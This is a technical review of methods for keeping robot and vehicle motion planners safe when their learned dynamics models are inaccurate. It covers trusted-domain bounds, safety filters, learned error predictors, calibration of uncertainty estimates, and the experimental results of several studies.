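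Knuth and colleagues discard training points with unusually large errors and draw a ball of radius $r$ around each of the others. Together, the balls form the domain. Because the vehicle may land up to $\varepsilon$ away from the prediction, the planner must stay at least $\varepsilon$ inside the edge. Staying within $r-\varepsilon$ of one of the remaining training points guarantees this. In the example, $r=0.1$ and $r-\varepsilon$ is 0.03. With $L=0.9$, $\varepsilon$ would be 0.11, more than the radius of the balls, and no point would qualify. Larger balls help only if $L$ is below 1, since otherwise the error limit grows at least as fast as the radius.

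### How the planner checks each step

Like Faroni and Berenson's planner, this one grows a tree of simulated motions. To extend the tree it draws random commands, and it accepts a command only if four conditions hold:

- the current state and the command together lie within $r-\varepsilon$ of a training point;
- the predicted next state lies within $r-\varepsilon$ of a state in the training data, so that a familiar command may exist there too;
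- no obstacle lies within $\varepsilon$ of the predicted state;
- a feedback law can return the vehicle to the plan from any state within $\varepsilon$ of it.

The feedback law relies on a model of the form $g(x,u)=g_0(x)+g_1(x)\,u$, in which the command $u$ enters linearly. Suppose the vehicle should be at $x_k$ but is at $\tilde x_k$. The controller solves

$$x_{k+1}=g_0(\tilde x_k)+g_1(\tilde x_k)\,\tilde u_k$$

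for the command $\tilde u_k$. According to the model, this command returns the vehicle to the plan in one step. In reality the vehicle lands within $\varepsilon$ of the planned state, and the controller repeats the correction. The error limit is therefore the same after a thousand steps as after one. Without corrections, it could grow with every step.

Corrections use part of the command range. If a full command moves the vehicle by 0.2 per step, undoing an error of 0.07 takes about 35 per cent of the range, and the plan may use only the rest. More seriously, the equation generally has a solution only if the vehicle has at least as many independent commands as state variables. A car described by two position coordinates, a heading and a speed has four state variables but only two commands, steering and acceleration, so the method does not apply to it.

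Knuth and colleagues first tested the planner on a simulated point moving in a plane. With 9,000 training examples, the error limit was 0.215, and the point never strayed more than 0.199 from its plan in 70 runs. With a standard tree planner that lacked the domain and feedback checks, the point strayed by 8.7 on average, even with the same feedback controller and the better of two learned models. The controller mattered as much as the domain, since errors averaged 12.8 when the first planner's commands were replayed without corrections.

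A simulated quadrotor with six independent commands stayed within about 0.01 of its plans, against a limit of 0.134, and flew 500 different plans among obstacles without a collision. A simulated robot arm came much closer to its limit of 0.111, with a largest deviation of 0.107 in 20 runs.

### A tube around the route

*Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) removed the restriction on the number of commands. It replaced the one-step correction with a controller that closes gaps gradually. Under this controller, two copies of the vehicle that start in slightly different states converge at a rate of at least $\lambda$. A neural network learns a contraction metric, a measure of distance under which this convergence holds.

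In the simplest case, the metric is ordinary distance. Let $q$ be the gap between the vehicle and its plan, $w$ the size of the controller's correction, $d$ the distance from the plan to a nearby training point and $e$ the training error there. The vehicle's actual state and command lie at most $d+q+w$ from that training point, so the Lipschitz bound gives

$$\dot q\le-\lambda q+L\,(d+q+w)+e$$

The first term closes the gap and the others open it. If the conditions along the route stay the same and $L<\lambda$, the gap cannot settle above

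$$\frac{L\,(d+w)+e}{\lambda-L}$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, $L=0.1$, $e=0.02$ and $w$ neglected, a route 0.1 from the data gets a tube of radius 0.075, and a route 0.5 away gets one of radius 0.175. If $L$ is larger than $\lambda$, model error opens the gap faster than the controller closes it, and the tube widens without limit.

With a general metric and corrections that grow with the gap, the contraction rate $\lambda$ must exceed a multiple of $L$. The constants that Chou and colleagues report for a planar quadrotor do not meet this condition, because $\lambda$ is 0.09 and the term subtracted from it is about 0.15. Their formula therefore gives a guaranteed tube that keeps widening throughout the flight, although the quadrotor's actual deviations stayed small.

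The planner calculates the tube for each proposed extension of its tree, starting from the width the branch has already accumulated. It rejects the extension if the tube leaves the trusted domain or touches an obstacle. A branch that has passed through poorly modelled states therefore has a wide tube and may not fit through a gap that a branch kept close to the data can pass.

If the radius of the balls around the training points is too small, the domain splits into disconnected pieces and the planner cannot get from one to another. If it is too large, $L$ and the tubes grow, and the controller may no longer contract everywhere. Chou and colleagues start from the smallest radius that connects the data, enlarge it as long as the controller still contracts, and choose the radius that leaves the most room for the tubes.

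They compared their planner with four variants that used a cruder error limit, ignored the trusted domain, or did both. The tests simulated a car, a quadrotor with two rotors, and a rope that a robot drags by one end. The car and the quadrotor have fewer commands than state variables. The table gives the number of runs in which the system left its predicted tube.

| Error limit and search area | Car (50 runs) | Quadrotor (65 runs) | Rope (10 runs) |
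|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound, inside the domain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average training error, inside the domain | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Largest training error, inside the domain | 0 (no plan in 19) | no plan in any run | 6 |
| Largest training error, anywhere | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Lipschitz bound, anywhere | 43 | 65 | 9 |

The first and last rows use the same formula, which fails outside the domain because Chou and colleagues estimated $L$ only inside it, and the error changes faster elsewhere. The third row shows why a single error limit for the whole domain works badly. The limit was so high for the quadrotor that no plan passed, and it was too low for the rope because errors between training points can exceed every training error.

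Planning took an average of six minutes for the car and nine for the rope. A vehicle could compute such a plan before it sets off but could not replan several times a second.

### Editing an unsafe command

A safety check can also sit between an ordinary planner and the vehicle. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, call this a predictive safety filter. At each step it receives a proposed command $u_L$ and looks for a backup plan of $N$ steps whose first command is as close to $u_L$ as possible:

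$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\lVert u_L-u_0\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=g(x_i,u_i),\quad (x_i,u_i)\in Z,\quad x_N\in S$$

In the simplified version, $Z$ is the region where the model is exact, and the plan must also respect the vehicle's physical limits and avoid obstacles. $S$ is a set of states in which a known controller can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. If the proposed command starts such a backup plan, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter applies the nearest command that does. If it finds no backup plan, it follows the rest of the previous one, which leads to $S$.

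For a ground vehicle, $S$ can simply be standing still on firm ground. Suppose the model is reliable for the next 8 metres and the vehicle can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It can then stop within that distance from at most 8 metres per second. If the planner commands 10 metres per second, the filter cuts the speed to slightly below 8. A glider in a strong current has no equally simple safe state, because it cannot hold its position.

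The full version also lets the vehicle enter uncertain regions cautiously. The true state then lies, with a chosen probability, inside a tube that widens along the backup plan, and the filter tightens all limits to leave room for the tube. Wabersich and Zeilinger don't use Lipschitz bounds to predict how much the tube widens because such bounds can be far too large.

The filter works with any planner, including one that treats its best estimate as exact, but it does not improve the planner's choices. If the planner keeps choosing a waypoint beyond an unmapped slope, the filter will keep stopping the vehicle at the edge. Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that the filter keeps the system safe without necessarily controlling it well.

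### Learning which transitions to reject

Instead of deriving a limit on the error, a program can learn to predict the error. LaGrassa, Lee and Kroemer (2024), in *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Model Preconditions for Inaccurate Dynamics Models*, call the region where a planner may use a model its precondition. They compare predicted and measured next states and fit a Gaussian process to the size of the difference. For each transition, meaning one action from one state, this gives an expected deviation $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The planner rejects the transition unless

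$$\mu(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma(s,a)<d_{\max}$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest deviation that the robot can tolerate or correct. With $d_{\max}=0.1$ and $\beta=2$, a transition with $\mu=0.04$ and $\sigma=0.02$ passes, and one with $\mu=0.04$ and $\sigma=0.04$ does not. The left side has the same form as the uncertainty penalty, but here no saving elsewhere on the route can buy back a rejected transition.

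This approach can be used with any kind of model, including a neural network, a simulator or a hand-written rule. A program can also learn the precondition from little data, because the precondition only has to cover enough states and actions to reach the goal. In one test, LaGrassa and colleagues had a real robot arm water a plant using a simple rule that ignored the leaves. They report an improvement of about 80 per cent after four real trajectories.

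During training, the robot deliberately tries transitions that the final precondition might reject. The value of $\beta$ starts at about $-2$, which favours uncertain transitions, and rises to about 2. These trials are acceptable because a failure only spills water, whereas a vehicle learning where its model fails on steep slopes would risk rolling over.

The stated confidence, which LaGrassa and colleagues set at 98 per cent, also applies to each transition separately. If the transitions were independent, a route of 50 would have only a 36 per cent chance of staying within the tolerance throughout. Deviations below $d_{\max}$ can also add up unless the robot corrects them on the way.

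### Drawing candidates from familiar actions

Several methods from 2026 loosen the idea further by drawing the planner's candidates from actions like those in the training data, without prohibiting any region. They use world models, which learn to predict what a camera will see or a compressed version of it. Planners for these models usually start from random noise, which for a walking robot means unrelated commands to every joint that no recording contains.

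In *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one network learns to translate each recorded sequence of four actions into a short code, and another translates codes back into actions suited to the current state. Training pushes the codes towards the same bell-shaped distribution from which the planner draws its first candidates, so a random code produces a plausible movement instead of a twitch.

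Let $e$ be the error of one prediction, which never exceeds some constant $B$. Let $Q$ be the distribution of codes in the training data for the current state and $P$ the planner's starting distribution. The average error over $P$ can exceed the average over $Q$ by at most $B$ times the largest difference in the probability that the two assign to any event. A standard inequality limits that difference, which gives

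$$E_P[e]\le E_Q[e]+B\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they coincide. Couso Coddou and colleagues measured a divergence below 0.001 when pooling all states, which would add about 2 per cent of $B$ to the bound. The formula requires the divergence within individual states, which can be larger. When they left out the training term that aligns the distributions, the pooled divergence rose to between 3.5 and 12.6. At those values, the added term is larger than $B$ and the bound is not useful.

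This guarantee is much weaker than the one a trusted domain provides. It limits only the average error, so single candidates can still have large errors, and it covers only one prediction step. It also applies only to the first candidates. As the cross-entropy method narrows its search, the candidates may drift to regions where the model's errors make them look better than they are. In one simulated navigation task, picking the best of the first candidates reached 94 per cent of distant goals, and refining the search lowered this to 69 per cent.

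Even so, the change raised success on goals 80 steps away from 42 to 62 per cent, averaged over four simulated tasks and three world models. The new models were no more accurate than the old ones on the recorded actions, and were sometimes less accurate. On the planner's first candidates, their errors were smaller in three of the four tasks, which suggests that much of the gain comes from querying the model about familiar actions. In the fourth task, success rose at long distances although accuracy did not.

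Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) use recorded actions more simply in *Back on Track*. Their program monitors a robot arm controlled by an existing policy and takes over briefly when the arm stops making progress. Its planner starts from the policy's proposed actions and varies them only in directions in which recorded actions vary. For a sequence of ten actions with six numbers each, 13 of the 60 directions account for 98 per cent of the recorded variation.

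In four simulated tasks, the full system succeeded in 80.9 per cent of runs, compared with 76.2 per cent when smooth random noise replaced the recorded directions. Crosby and colleagues state that their choice reduces exploitation of the world model but does not eliminate it. In a larger test of ten tasks with 3,000 runs, 369 runs succeeded that would have failed without the interventions, and 102 failed that would have succeeded. In one task, the model predicted that the arm would grasp a thin wine bottle, but the arm sometimes knocked it over.

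A planner that draws its actions from a recording can still propose a familiar action in the wrong place. If the recording contains many sharp turns at 5 metres per second, all on dry gravel, the planner can propose the same turn on wet clay. For a waypoint planner, this approach therefore guards mainly against unusual steering and speed commands, and much less against unfamiliar ground.

### Declining to use the model

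A program can also check each decision after the planner has made it. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, propose such a test as part of a method called CURE. It compares the planner's choice with each alternative action $b$ and computes

$$\mathrm{Cert}_b=\text{predicted gain over }b\;-\;\hat\varepsilon\,\lVert\alpha_b-\alpha_\pi\rVert$$

Here $\hat\varepsilon$ is the model's error on held-out data. Each $\alpha$ is the probability of choosing an action divided by the share of recordings in which that action occurs, so it is large for rare actions. CURE accepts the decision only if this figure stays above a small negative tolerance for every alternative that the data cover.

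If the planner picks action $a$ outright, and $a$ and $b$ make up shares $p_a$ and $p_b$ of the recordings in that situation, the last factor is $\sqrt{1/p_a+1/p_b}$. Suppose the predicted gain is 0.3 and the model error is 0.05. If each action makes up a quarter of the recordings, the deduction is 0.14 and the choice passes CURE's test. If $a$ makes up only 0.5 per cent of them and $b$ still makes up a quarter, the deduction is 0.71 and the choice fails.

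Kim and colleagues measured regret, which is 0 for the best available action and averages 1 for a random one. In a simulated task of pushing blocks across a table, 22 per cent of the decisions passed, with an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Picking the same share by the visual quality of the predicted video gave a regret of 0.49, worse than for the decisions left out.

Many good decisions also fail the test. When a quarter of the recordings departed from the default action, the models chose almost perfectly, but only 37 per cent of their decisions passed. When 0.5 per cent of the recordings departed from it, 4 per cent of decisions passed. The next step in CURE is to collect new recordings of the missing actions. In the block-pushing task, adding 300 of these cut the average regret from 0.73 to 0.29.

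### Tests on vehicles

None of these studies tested its method on a physical vehicle. For each one, the table lists the test closest to a vehicle and any test that used real equipment.

| Source | Closest test to a vehicle | Test with real equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Knuth and colleagues | Simulated quadrotor | None |
| Chou and colleagues | Simulated car and quadrotor | None |
| Wabersich and Zeilinger | Simulated pendulum | None |
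| LaGrassa and colleagues | Robot on a grid with icy cells | Arm watering a plant |
| Couso Coddou and colleagues | Simulated four-legged robot in a maze | None |
| Crosby and colleagues | Simulated arm | Arm opening a lunchbox |
| Kim and colleagues | Simulated ball and arm | Recorded video of robots pushing blocks |

The simulated car is closest to the off-road case, but its motion followed four simple equations that left out slip, slopes and soil. Its 50,000 training points also covered the relevant positions, headings and speeds evenly, which no collection of driving tracks does.

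### How the guarantees can fail

The Lipschitz bound is a theorem, but it needs the true value of $L$, which is unknown. Knuth and colleagues estimate it by drawing batches of point pairs from the domain and computing how steeply the error changes between the points in each pair. They record the steepest slope in each batch, fit a distribution with a finite upper limit to these maxima, and use that limit plus a safety margin as $L$. They choose the margin so that the estimate is at least the true value with a probability of 97.5 per cent. The method needs three such constants, so the overall guarantee holds with a probability of about 93 per cent. This figure is exact only for infinitely large batches.

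The estimate of $L$ can miss a small hazard. If a patch of ice takes up 0.1 per cent of the domain, 1,000 random samples have a 37 per cent chance of missing it, and the estimated $L$ then does not account for the ice. The samples also have to be random and independent, which samples from recorded drives are not. To collect suitable samples, a vehicle would have to try random commands at random speeds all over the domain.

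The assumption that the error changes gradually may also not hold on real ground. If the error jumps from 0.02 to 0.5 within a distance of 0.01, as it might at the edge of a ditch, the slope is 48, but the planner of Knuth and colleagues requires a slope below 1. Random variation can also make the slope too steep. If two passes over gravel differ by 0.01 in their starting points and commands and by 0.02 in their errors, the slope is 2. Knuth and colleagues and Chou and colleagues both assume that the same command in the same state always has the same result.

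The data needed grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. If every state variable and command ranges from 0 to 1 and the spacing must be 0.1, a regular grid needs about 10,000 points in four dimensions, 3.4 million in six and 1.6 billion in eight. The car has six dimensions, four for its state and two for its commands. The quadrotor of Knuth and colleagues has twelve and would need some 700 trillion points.

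They had 9 million points. The reported constants imply a spacing of up to about 0.6, so the bound was useful because $L$ was small. The learned model had a simple, partly known structure, and its errors changed slowly. For the rope, which had 22 state variables and two commands, Chou and colleagues collected 41,000 points around three demonstrations instead of trying to cover the whole space, and the planner had to stay close to those movements.

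All of these limits assume the conditions under which the data were collected. If rain changes the vehicle's response by up to $\Delta$, the error limit rises from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+\Delta$, and $\Delta$ can't be estimated from the old data. With the earlier limit of 0.07, a change of 0.1 would raise the possible error to 0.17, but the planner would still check for obstacles only within 0.07. The vehicle can detect the change only after driving onto the wet ground, by comparing each measured step with its prediction. An error clearly above $\varepsilon$ proves that the bound no longer holds.

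## Whether a model's own uncertainty shows where it is wrong

A planner that penalizes uncertainty, or that learns which transitions to reject, must rely on an estimate of the model's error because it chooses a route before that error can be measured. The estimate helps only if it is high where the error is large.

A model's uncertainty estimates can be wrong in scale or in ranking. If every standard deviation is half of what it should be, a designer can correct the scale by doubling them all. But multiplying the estimates doesn't change their order, so it doesn't help when the model gives lower uncertainty to ground it predicts badly than to ground it predicts well. Penalizing uncertainty then pushes the planner towards the errors.

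### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

For an ensemble, a short identity shows what disagreement leaves out. With $f$ for the true value, $\hat f_i$ for the prediction of member $i$ and $\bar f$ for the mean prediction,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\hat f_i-f)^2=(\bar f-f)^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\hat f_i-\bar f)^2$$

The left side is the average squared error of the members. A planner can compute the last term, which is their disagreement, but not the squared error of the mean, which depends on the true value. Suppose three networks predict that the wheels will slip by 9, 10 and 11 per cent on a bank, but they actually slip by 40 per cent. The disagreement is 0.67, while the squared error of the mean is 900.

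Networks that learn from the same recordings tend to share mistakes of this kind. They also receive the same inputs, so without information about friction, none of them can distinguish firm soil from loose soil of the same shape.

Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, point to another cause of model error, model inadequacy. A model is inadequate if no setting of its parameters can reproduce the truth, so more data does not remove this error. Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout aim instead to measure uncertainty about which parameters are best.

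The members of an ensemble can agree on a badly wrong answer even outside the range of the data, where they are supposed to disagree. Water resistance, for example, grows roughly with the square of speed, but suppose engineers fit a straight line to measurements between 0 and 1 metre per second. In units where the true resistance is $v^2$, the best line is $v-\tfrac16$, which is 0.17 too low at 1 metre per second and 0.08 too high at half that speed. If each member of an ensemble were such a line, fitted to plenty of data, the members would be nearly identical. At 2 metres per second, they would all predict about 1.83, while the true resistance is 4.

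Abbas and colleagues tested several uncertainty estimates on an artificial curve, $x+\sin 4x+\sin 13x$, with 5,000 training points. The largest network could fit the curve, and an ensemble of such networks showed large disagreement only outside the training range, as intended. Smaller networks missed parts of the curve inside the range, and neither ensembles nor dropout reliably showed which parts.

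A variance that the network learns to predict along with its answer did show where. For a training example with error $e$ and predicted variance $\sigma^2$, the training loss is the one-variable form of the one that Gibson and colleagues use:

$$\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac12\ln\sigma^2$$

Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero gives $\sigma^2=e^2$, so training pushes the predicted variance towards the squared error, whatever caused the error. In effect, the network treats the part of the curve it cannot fit as noise. But training adjusts the variance only where there are data, so elsewhere the predicted variance need not match the error.

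Learned variance and ensemble disagreement can detect different errors. Abbas and colleagues combined them in a simulated task in which a two-part body, loosely based on a gymnast, swings on a high bar. They used 20 networks with only four hidden units each, too few to represent the motion well. During training, they repeatedly measured how strongly each estimate correlated with the true squared error on transitions the program had experienced. Disagreement became less informative as training went on, while learned variance became more informative. The combined estimate had the strongest correlation throughout.

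In a related test, the program gave less weight to simulated futures with high uncertainty. When it measured uncertainty by how much the networks in the ensemble disagreed, it performed well at first, but its performance consistently collapsed later in training, presumably because the networks had settled on similar wrong answers. Performance did not collapse when the program used learned variance instead. An ensemble can therefore become more confident as it collects more data and still be wrong.

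These networks were deliberately small, and a larger one might represent the motion well. But a larger network can't make up for a missing input, such as the friction of the mound in Zuo and colleagues' field trial. If a model had been trained on drives over both firm and loose mounds, its learned variance could have been high for mounds in general. With only firm mounds in training, learned variance and ensemble disagreement could both have been low. Gibson and colleagues' off-road model uses a learned variance without an ensemble, so the results on the high bar support their suggestion to add one.

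### Ocean currents and oil spills

Hollinger, de Menezes Pereira and Sukhatme (2013), in *Learning Uncertainty Models for Reliable Operation of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, wanted to add confidence estimates to ocean forecasts, which typically lack them. They found that the commonly used variance measures of Gaussian processes did not accurately reflect the errors in predicted currents. One likely reason is that the standard variance, as explained earlier, does not depend on the measured values once the kernel settings are fixed, so it is the same in a steady current as at the edge of an eddy.

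They proposed interpolation variance instead. In its usual form, this measure compares the nearby values $y_i$ with the prediction $\hat y$ that combines them, using the same weights $w_i$, which add up to 1:

$$s^2=\sum_i w_i\,(y_i-\hat y)^2$$

If two equally weighted neighbours both have a current of 0.3 metres per second, the prediction is 0.3 and the interpolation variance is zero. If the neighbours have currents of 0.1 and 0.5, the prediction is still 0.3, but the standard deviation is 0.2 metres per second. The variance rises where the data change abruptly, but it can miss an eddy that lies entirely between two points with similar values.

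In early work on this idea, Hollinger, de Menezes Pereira and colleagues (2012) reported only modest improvements with a simulated vehicle in *Towards Improved Prediction of Ocean Processes Using Statistical Machine Learning*. In 2013 the group ran a planner with the new measure on a vehicle off Southern California and reported better safety and reliability. Hollinger, de Menezes Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning uncertainty in predictive ocean models for safe and reliable navigation*, then combined Gaussian processes with interpolation variance in two planners, one for fairly steady currents and one for fast, variable ones. Both planners weigh the possible results of each move by their probability. Field tests on gliders over several weeks show that the approach is practical at sea, but not that the estimate finds every large error.

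The Gaussian process also did badly when Yanes Luis and colleagues compared it with dropout, an ensemble and evidential regression on 400 held-out simulated oil spills per sensor. To calculate calibration error, they grouped map cells by predicted uncertainty and measured how far each group's average squared error was from that prediction. Lower is better for every figure in the table.

| Method | Map error, contact sensor | Calibration error, contact sensor | Calibration error, overhead camera |
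|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential regression | 0.027 | 0.0013 | 0.0016 |
| Ensemble | 0.059 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| Dropout | 0.099 | 0.0110 | 0.0063 |
| Gaussian process | 0.115 | 0.0096 | 0.0241 |

Yanes Luis and colleagues attribute the Gaussian process's poor result to its single length scale. With the contact sensor, though, dropout had a slightly higher calibration error than the Gaussian process. The comparison also favours the networks because they were trained on 1,600 simulated spills before the test, while the Gaussian process used only measurements from the test spill.

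Yanes Luis and colleagues also rescale uncertainties and errors to a common range before comparing them, so uncertainty estimates that are ten times too small everywhere can still score well. They tested on spills from the same simulator as the training spills, so the results give little evidence of how the estimates would do in unfamiliar conditions. They leave to future work whether the better estimates lead to better routes.

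*Modeling of AUV Dynamics with Limited Resources* (Tešnar, Wehbe and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) uses uncertainty estimates to make the continued training of an underwater vehicle's motion model more efficient. A poor estimate there wastes storage or slows learning, but in a route planner it can cause the loss of the vehicle.

### When a penalty led to more collisions

The most direct challenge to uncertainty penalties comes from Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*. A simulated robot crosses a square arena, 10 metres on a side, with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It has a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, with 32 beams and a range of 5 metres. It does not observe how the obstacles move. At each step the planner compares 50 candidate sequences of ten actions and minimizes

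$$\text{distance to the goal}+\lambda\,R$$

apart from a small cost for effort. $R$ is a risk signal and $\lambda$ its weight. Wang kept the motion model and the planner fixed and changed only the signal.

The first of the four signals was the model's own uncertainty, which Wang computed from the disagreement within a three-member ensemble, or with dropout for single networks. The second came from a small network trained on about 50,000 past steps, each labelled by whether it ended in a collision. The other two used lidar geometry. One was the time until the candidate path came within 40 centimetres of an obstacle, and the other was the smallest distance to an obstacle along the path. Each collision rate in the table comes from 200 runs.

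| Weight of the signal | Model uncertainty | Learned collision predictor | Time to collision | Smallest lidar distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.97 | not given | 1.00 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a signal is higher for a randomly chosen state with a collision than for one without. The model's uncertainty had an AUC of 0.60, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Over about 50,000 visited states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to the nearest obstacle was 0.108, so uncertainty accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in closeness.

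The correlation also depended on the surroundings. It was 0.04 in open space, 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. According to Wang, moving obstacles are easy to predict once the robot has observed them, so disagreement near them is low. The penalty then steers the robot towards places where disagreement is low, including narrow gaps beside a moving obstacle.

The evidence that the penalty did harm is weaker than it looks from the table. Collisions rose from 52 to 68, or from 26 to 34 per cent, but if the two sets of runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8 per cent of the time. Wang used the same starting positions and obstacles in both sets, which could make the comparison more precise, but the paper's significance test compares the uncertainty penalty with the learned predictor, not with no penalty. A sizeable benefit is still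 unlikely. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95 per cent range for the change in the collision rate is from a fall of about one percentage point to a rise of 17.

Another reason for caution is that this is a single-author workshop paper, and workshops usually review papers less thoroughly than full conferences do. The spread of only three normally distributed predictions has a typical random error of about half its size, so a larger ensemble might have produced a stronger correlation. It is also hard to see how the learned predictor could reach an AUC of 0.97. By the paper's description, it receives the robot's position, heading, speeds and action but no lidar readings, although the obstacles are in new places in every run.

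### Model error and danger are different things

Wang correlated the uncertainty with closeness to obstacles, not with the error of the motion model. Even if the numbers are exactly right, they don't show whether the uncertainty is high where the model is wrong. A model can predict perfectly that the robot will hit a wall. Its uncertainty there should then be low, so a planner needs a separate penalty for hitting the wall.

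Without a risk signal, the planner's objective in this experiment contained only distance to the goal and effort, with no cost for obstacles. A waypoint planner normally already has a cost for known obstacles and adds uncertainty to account for errors in its model or map. The experiment shows that uncertainty is a poor replacement for an obstacle cost, but it does not show whether an uncertainty penalty helps a planner that already has an obstacle cost.

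Better predictions also had little effect on collisions in this arena. In a separate comparison, Wang increased one model's training data from 25 to 400 runs. Its prediction error fell by 70 per cent, but the collision rate fell only from 16 to 14 per cent. If removing most of the model's error prevents so few collisions, a penalty that steers around the remaining error can't be expected to prevent many more.

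Wang also limits the claim to settings where the robot observes only part of its environment and a small change of path can turn a safe run into a failure. Where the robot observes everything and costs change smoothly, uncertainty penalties "behave more sensibly". Off-road driving has partial observation and sharp boundaries between safe and failed runs, so this restriction does not exclude it.

How much an uncertainty term helps probably depends on whether the model is uncertain in the same places that are dangerous. In Manoharan and colleagues' test, bumps hid the craters, and the uncertainty term cut failures by almost half. In Wang's arena, the danger often lay beside obstacles that the robot could see. An off-road vehicle faces both hidden dangers, such as a ditch behind a ridge, and visible ones, such as a tree, and needs a different term for each.

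Based on this result, Wang recommends that designers check any signal against recorded outcomes before adding it to a planner's cost function, and reject it if its correlation with those outcomes is below 0.3 or its AUC is below 0.65. The thresholds come from one simulated task, but the check takes little work if the recordings exist.

### Learning the error from past errors

A planner can use a second network to predict the model's error instead of relying on the model's own uncertainty. In *Complex Terrain Navigation via Model Error Prediction*, Polevoy, Knuth and colleagues (2021) did this on a Clearpath Husky robot in grassland and among trees. Laser maps often treat tall grass as an obstacle because it is shaped like a bush. The robot's motion reveals the difference, since it roughly follows its predicted path through grass but stops at a bush.

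The motion model is a simple formula that moves the robot at the commanded speed and turning rate. For a two-second sequence of commands, Polevoy and colleagues define the error as the largest gap between the predicted states $x_k$ and the measured states $\hat x_k$:

$$\tau=\max_k\lVert x_k-\hat x_k\rVert$$

A network learns to predict $\tau$ from the proposed commands and two camera images taken a second apart. The robot produces its own training examples as it drives, since every two seconds yield a measured error. The planner draws 128 candidates and rewards progress towards the goal. At the Husky's top speed of 0.8 metres per second, it ignores predicted errors below about 16 centimetres and penalizes larger ones exponentially. A penalty proportional to the error had not kept the robot out of dangerous situations.

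Training used 20 minutes of simulated driving and 30 minutes of real driving. An operator steered for the first 15 minutes of real driving and deliberately hit some bushes. The planner then drove five three-minute rounds, with retraining on the new data, and had 1, 2, 3, 2 and 0 collisions. Letting the planner drive matters because the network has to predict errors for the actions the planner will choose, which differ from an operator's.

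In the test, the robot had to visit five waypoints spread over about 70 metres, four of them in an area it had not seen in training. On the first attempt, it got stuck at a bush halfway through the new area. Polevoy and colleagues retrained the network with data from that attempt and ran the course again, and the robot reached all five waypoints. The second run shows that the robot can learn from a failure, but not how it performs on wholly unfamiliar ground. The researchers did not compare their planner with one that used an ensemble or one without error prediction.

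The predicted error has two advantages over ensemble disagreement. It is in metres, so a designer can compare it with the width of a gap, and it includes mistakes that all members of an ensemble would share. But the error predictor is also learned, so it can be wrong about a kind of bush that was not in its training data. Polevoy and colleagues expect unfamiliar images to generally produce high predicted errors, because the network can only output positive numbers. A robot trained among trees did become more cautious after a snowfall, and it still reached its goal. The bush in the first trial is a counterexample to this expectation, and Polevoy and colleagues list a measure of confidence in the network's predictions as future work.

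Collecting the data can also be dangerous. Training the network requires examples of large errors, which the Husky collected by driving into bushes at walking pace or slower. Rollovers in a fast vehicle are too dangerous to collect this way. Polevoy and colleagues suggest using low-speed collisions to generate artificial examples of high-speed ones, but they did not test this. On steep ground or near water, a builder would have to rely on small errors, such as extra slip, as a warning of larger ones.

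### Recalibrating an estimate

If a model's uncertainty estimates rank its errors correctly and only their scale is wrong, a builder can correct the scale afterwards. Estimates are well calibrated if, for example, regions that should contain the true position 90 per cent of the time do so in about 90 per cent of cases. *ELLIPSE* (Dong, Chung and colleagues, 2026) applies such a correction to a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, as it climbs stairs. Its network learns from human demonstrations to predict the next five waypoints, half a metre apart. For each waypoint it also predicts an ellipse that should contain the human's waypoint with a stated probability.

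The stated probabilities were about right on the training staircases, but the ellipses were too small on new ones. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the weakness noted earlier, that nothing forces evidential regression's uncertainty to rise on unfamiliar inputs. The same method did well on simulated oil spills, but the test and training cases there came from the same source, so those results don't show how it handles unfamiliar inputs.

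The correction uses a separate set of recordings. For each recorded waypoint, the program finds the smallest ellipse that contains it and notes the probability the network assigned to that ellipse. It then counts how many waypoints fall within the ellipses for each probability and fits a curve that never decreases to these counts, a method called isotonic regression. If the network's 90 per cent ellipses contain only 65 per cent of the waypoints and its 98 per cent ellipses contain 90 per cent, the program uses the 98 per cent ellipse when a user asks for a 90 per cent one.

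Dong and colleagues calibrated on two new staircases and tested on two others. They also created extra training examples by computing what the laser scanner would have measured if the robot had been up to 20 centimetres to the side and turned by up to 30 degrees. The table gives results from runs in which the robot followed its own predictions, for ellipses that should contain 90 per cent of the waypoints. Ranges are across the five waypoints.

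| Extra viewpoints in training | Extra viewpoints in calibration | Waypoints inside | Area of the ellipse, nearest to farthest waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 84–92% | 0.10–0.88 m² |
| No | No | 49–73% | 0.06–0.69 m² |
| No | Yes | 73–91% | 0.22–1.52 m² |

Recalibration on the original demonstrations alone left the robot's predictions badly overconfident, because the demonstrations contained few of the positions it reached on its own. Adding the extra viewpoints to the calibration data improved coverage but increased the ellipses' areas by a factor of roughly two or more. Adding them to the training data as well gave smaller ellipses with better coverage at most waypoints. The correction assumes that later errors will be about as large as those in the calibration set. After calibration on two staircases, that is plausible for the next two of a similar kind, but not for a ladder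 or a snow-covered slope.

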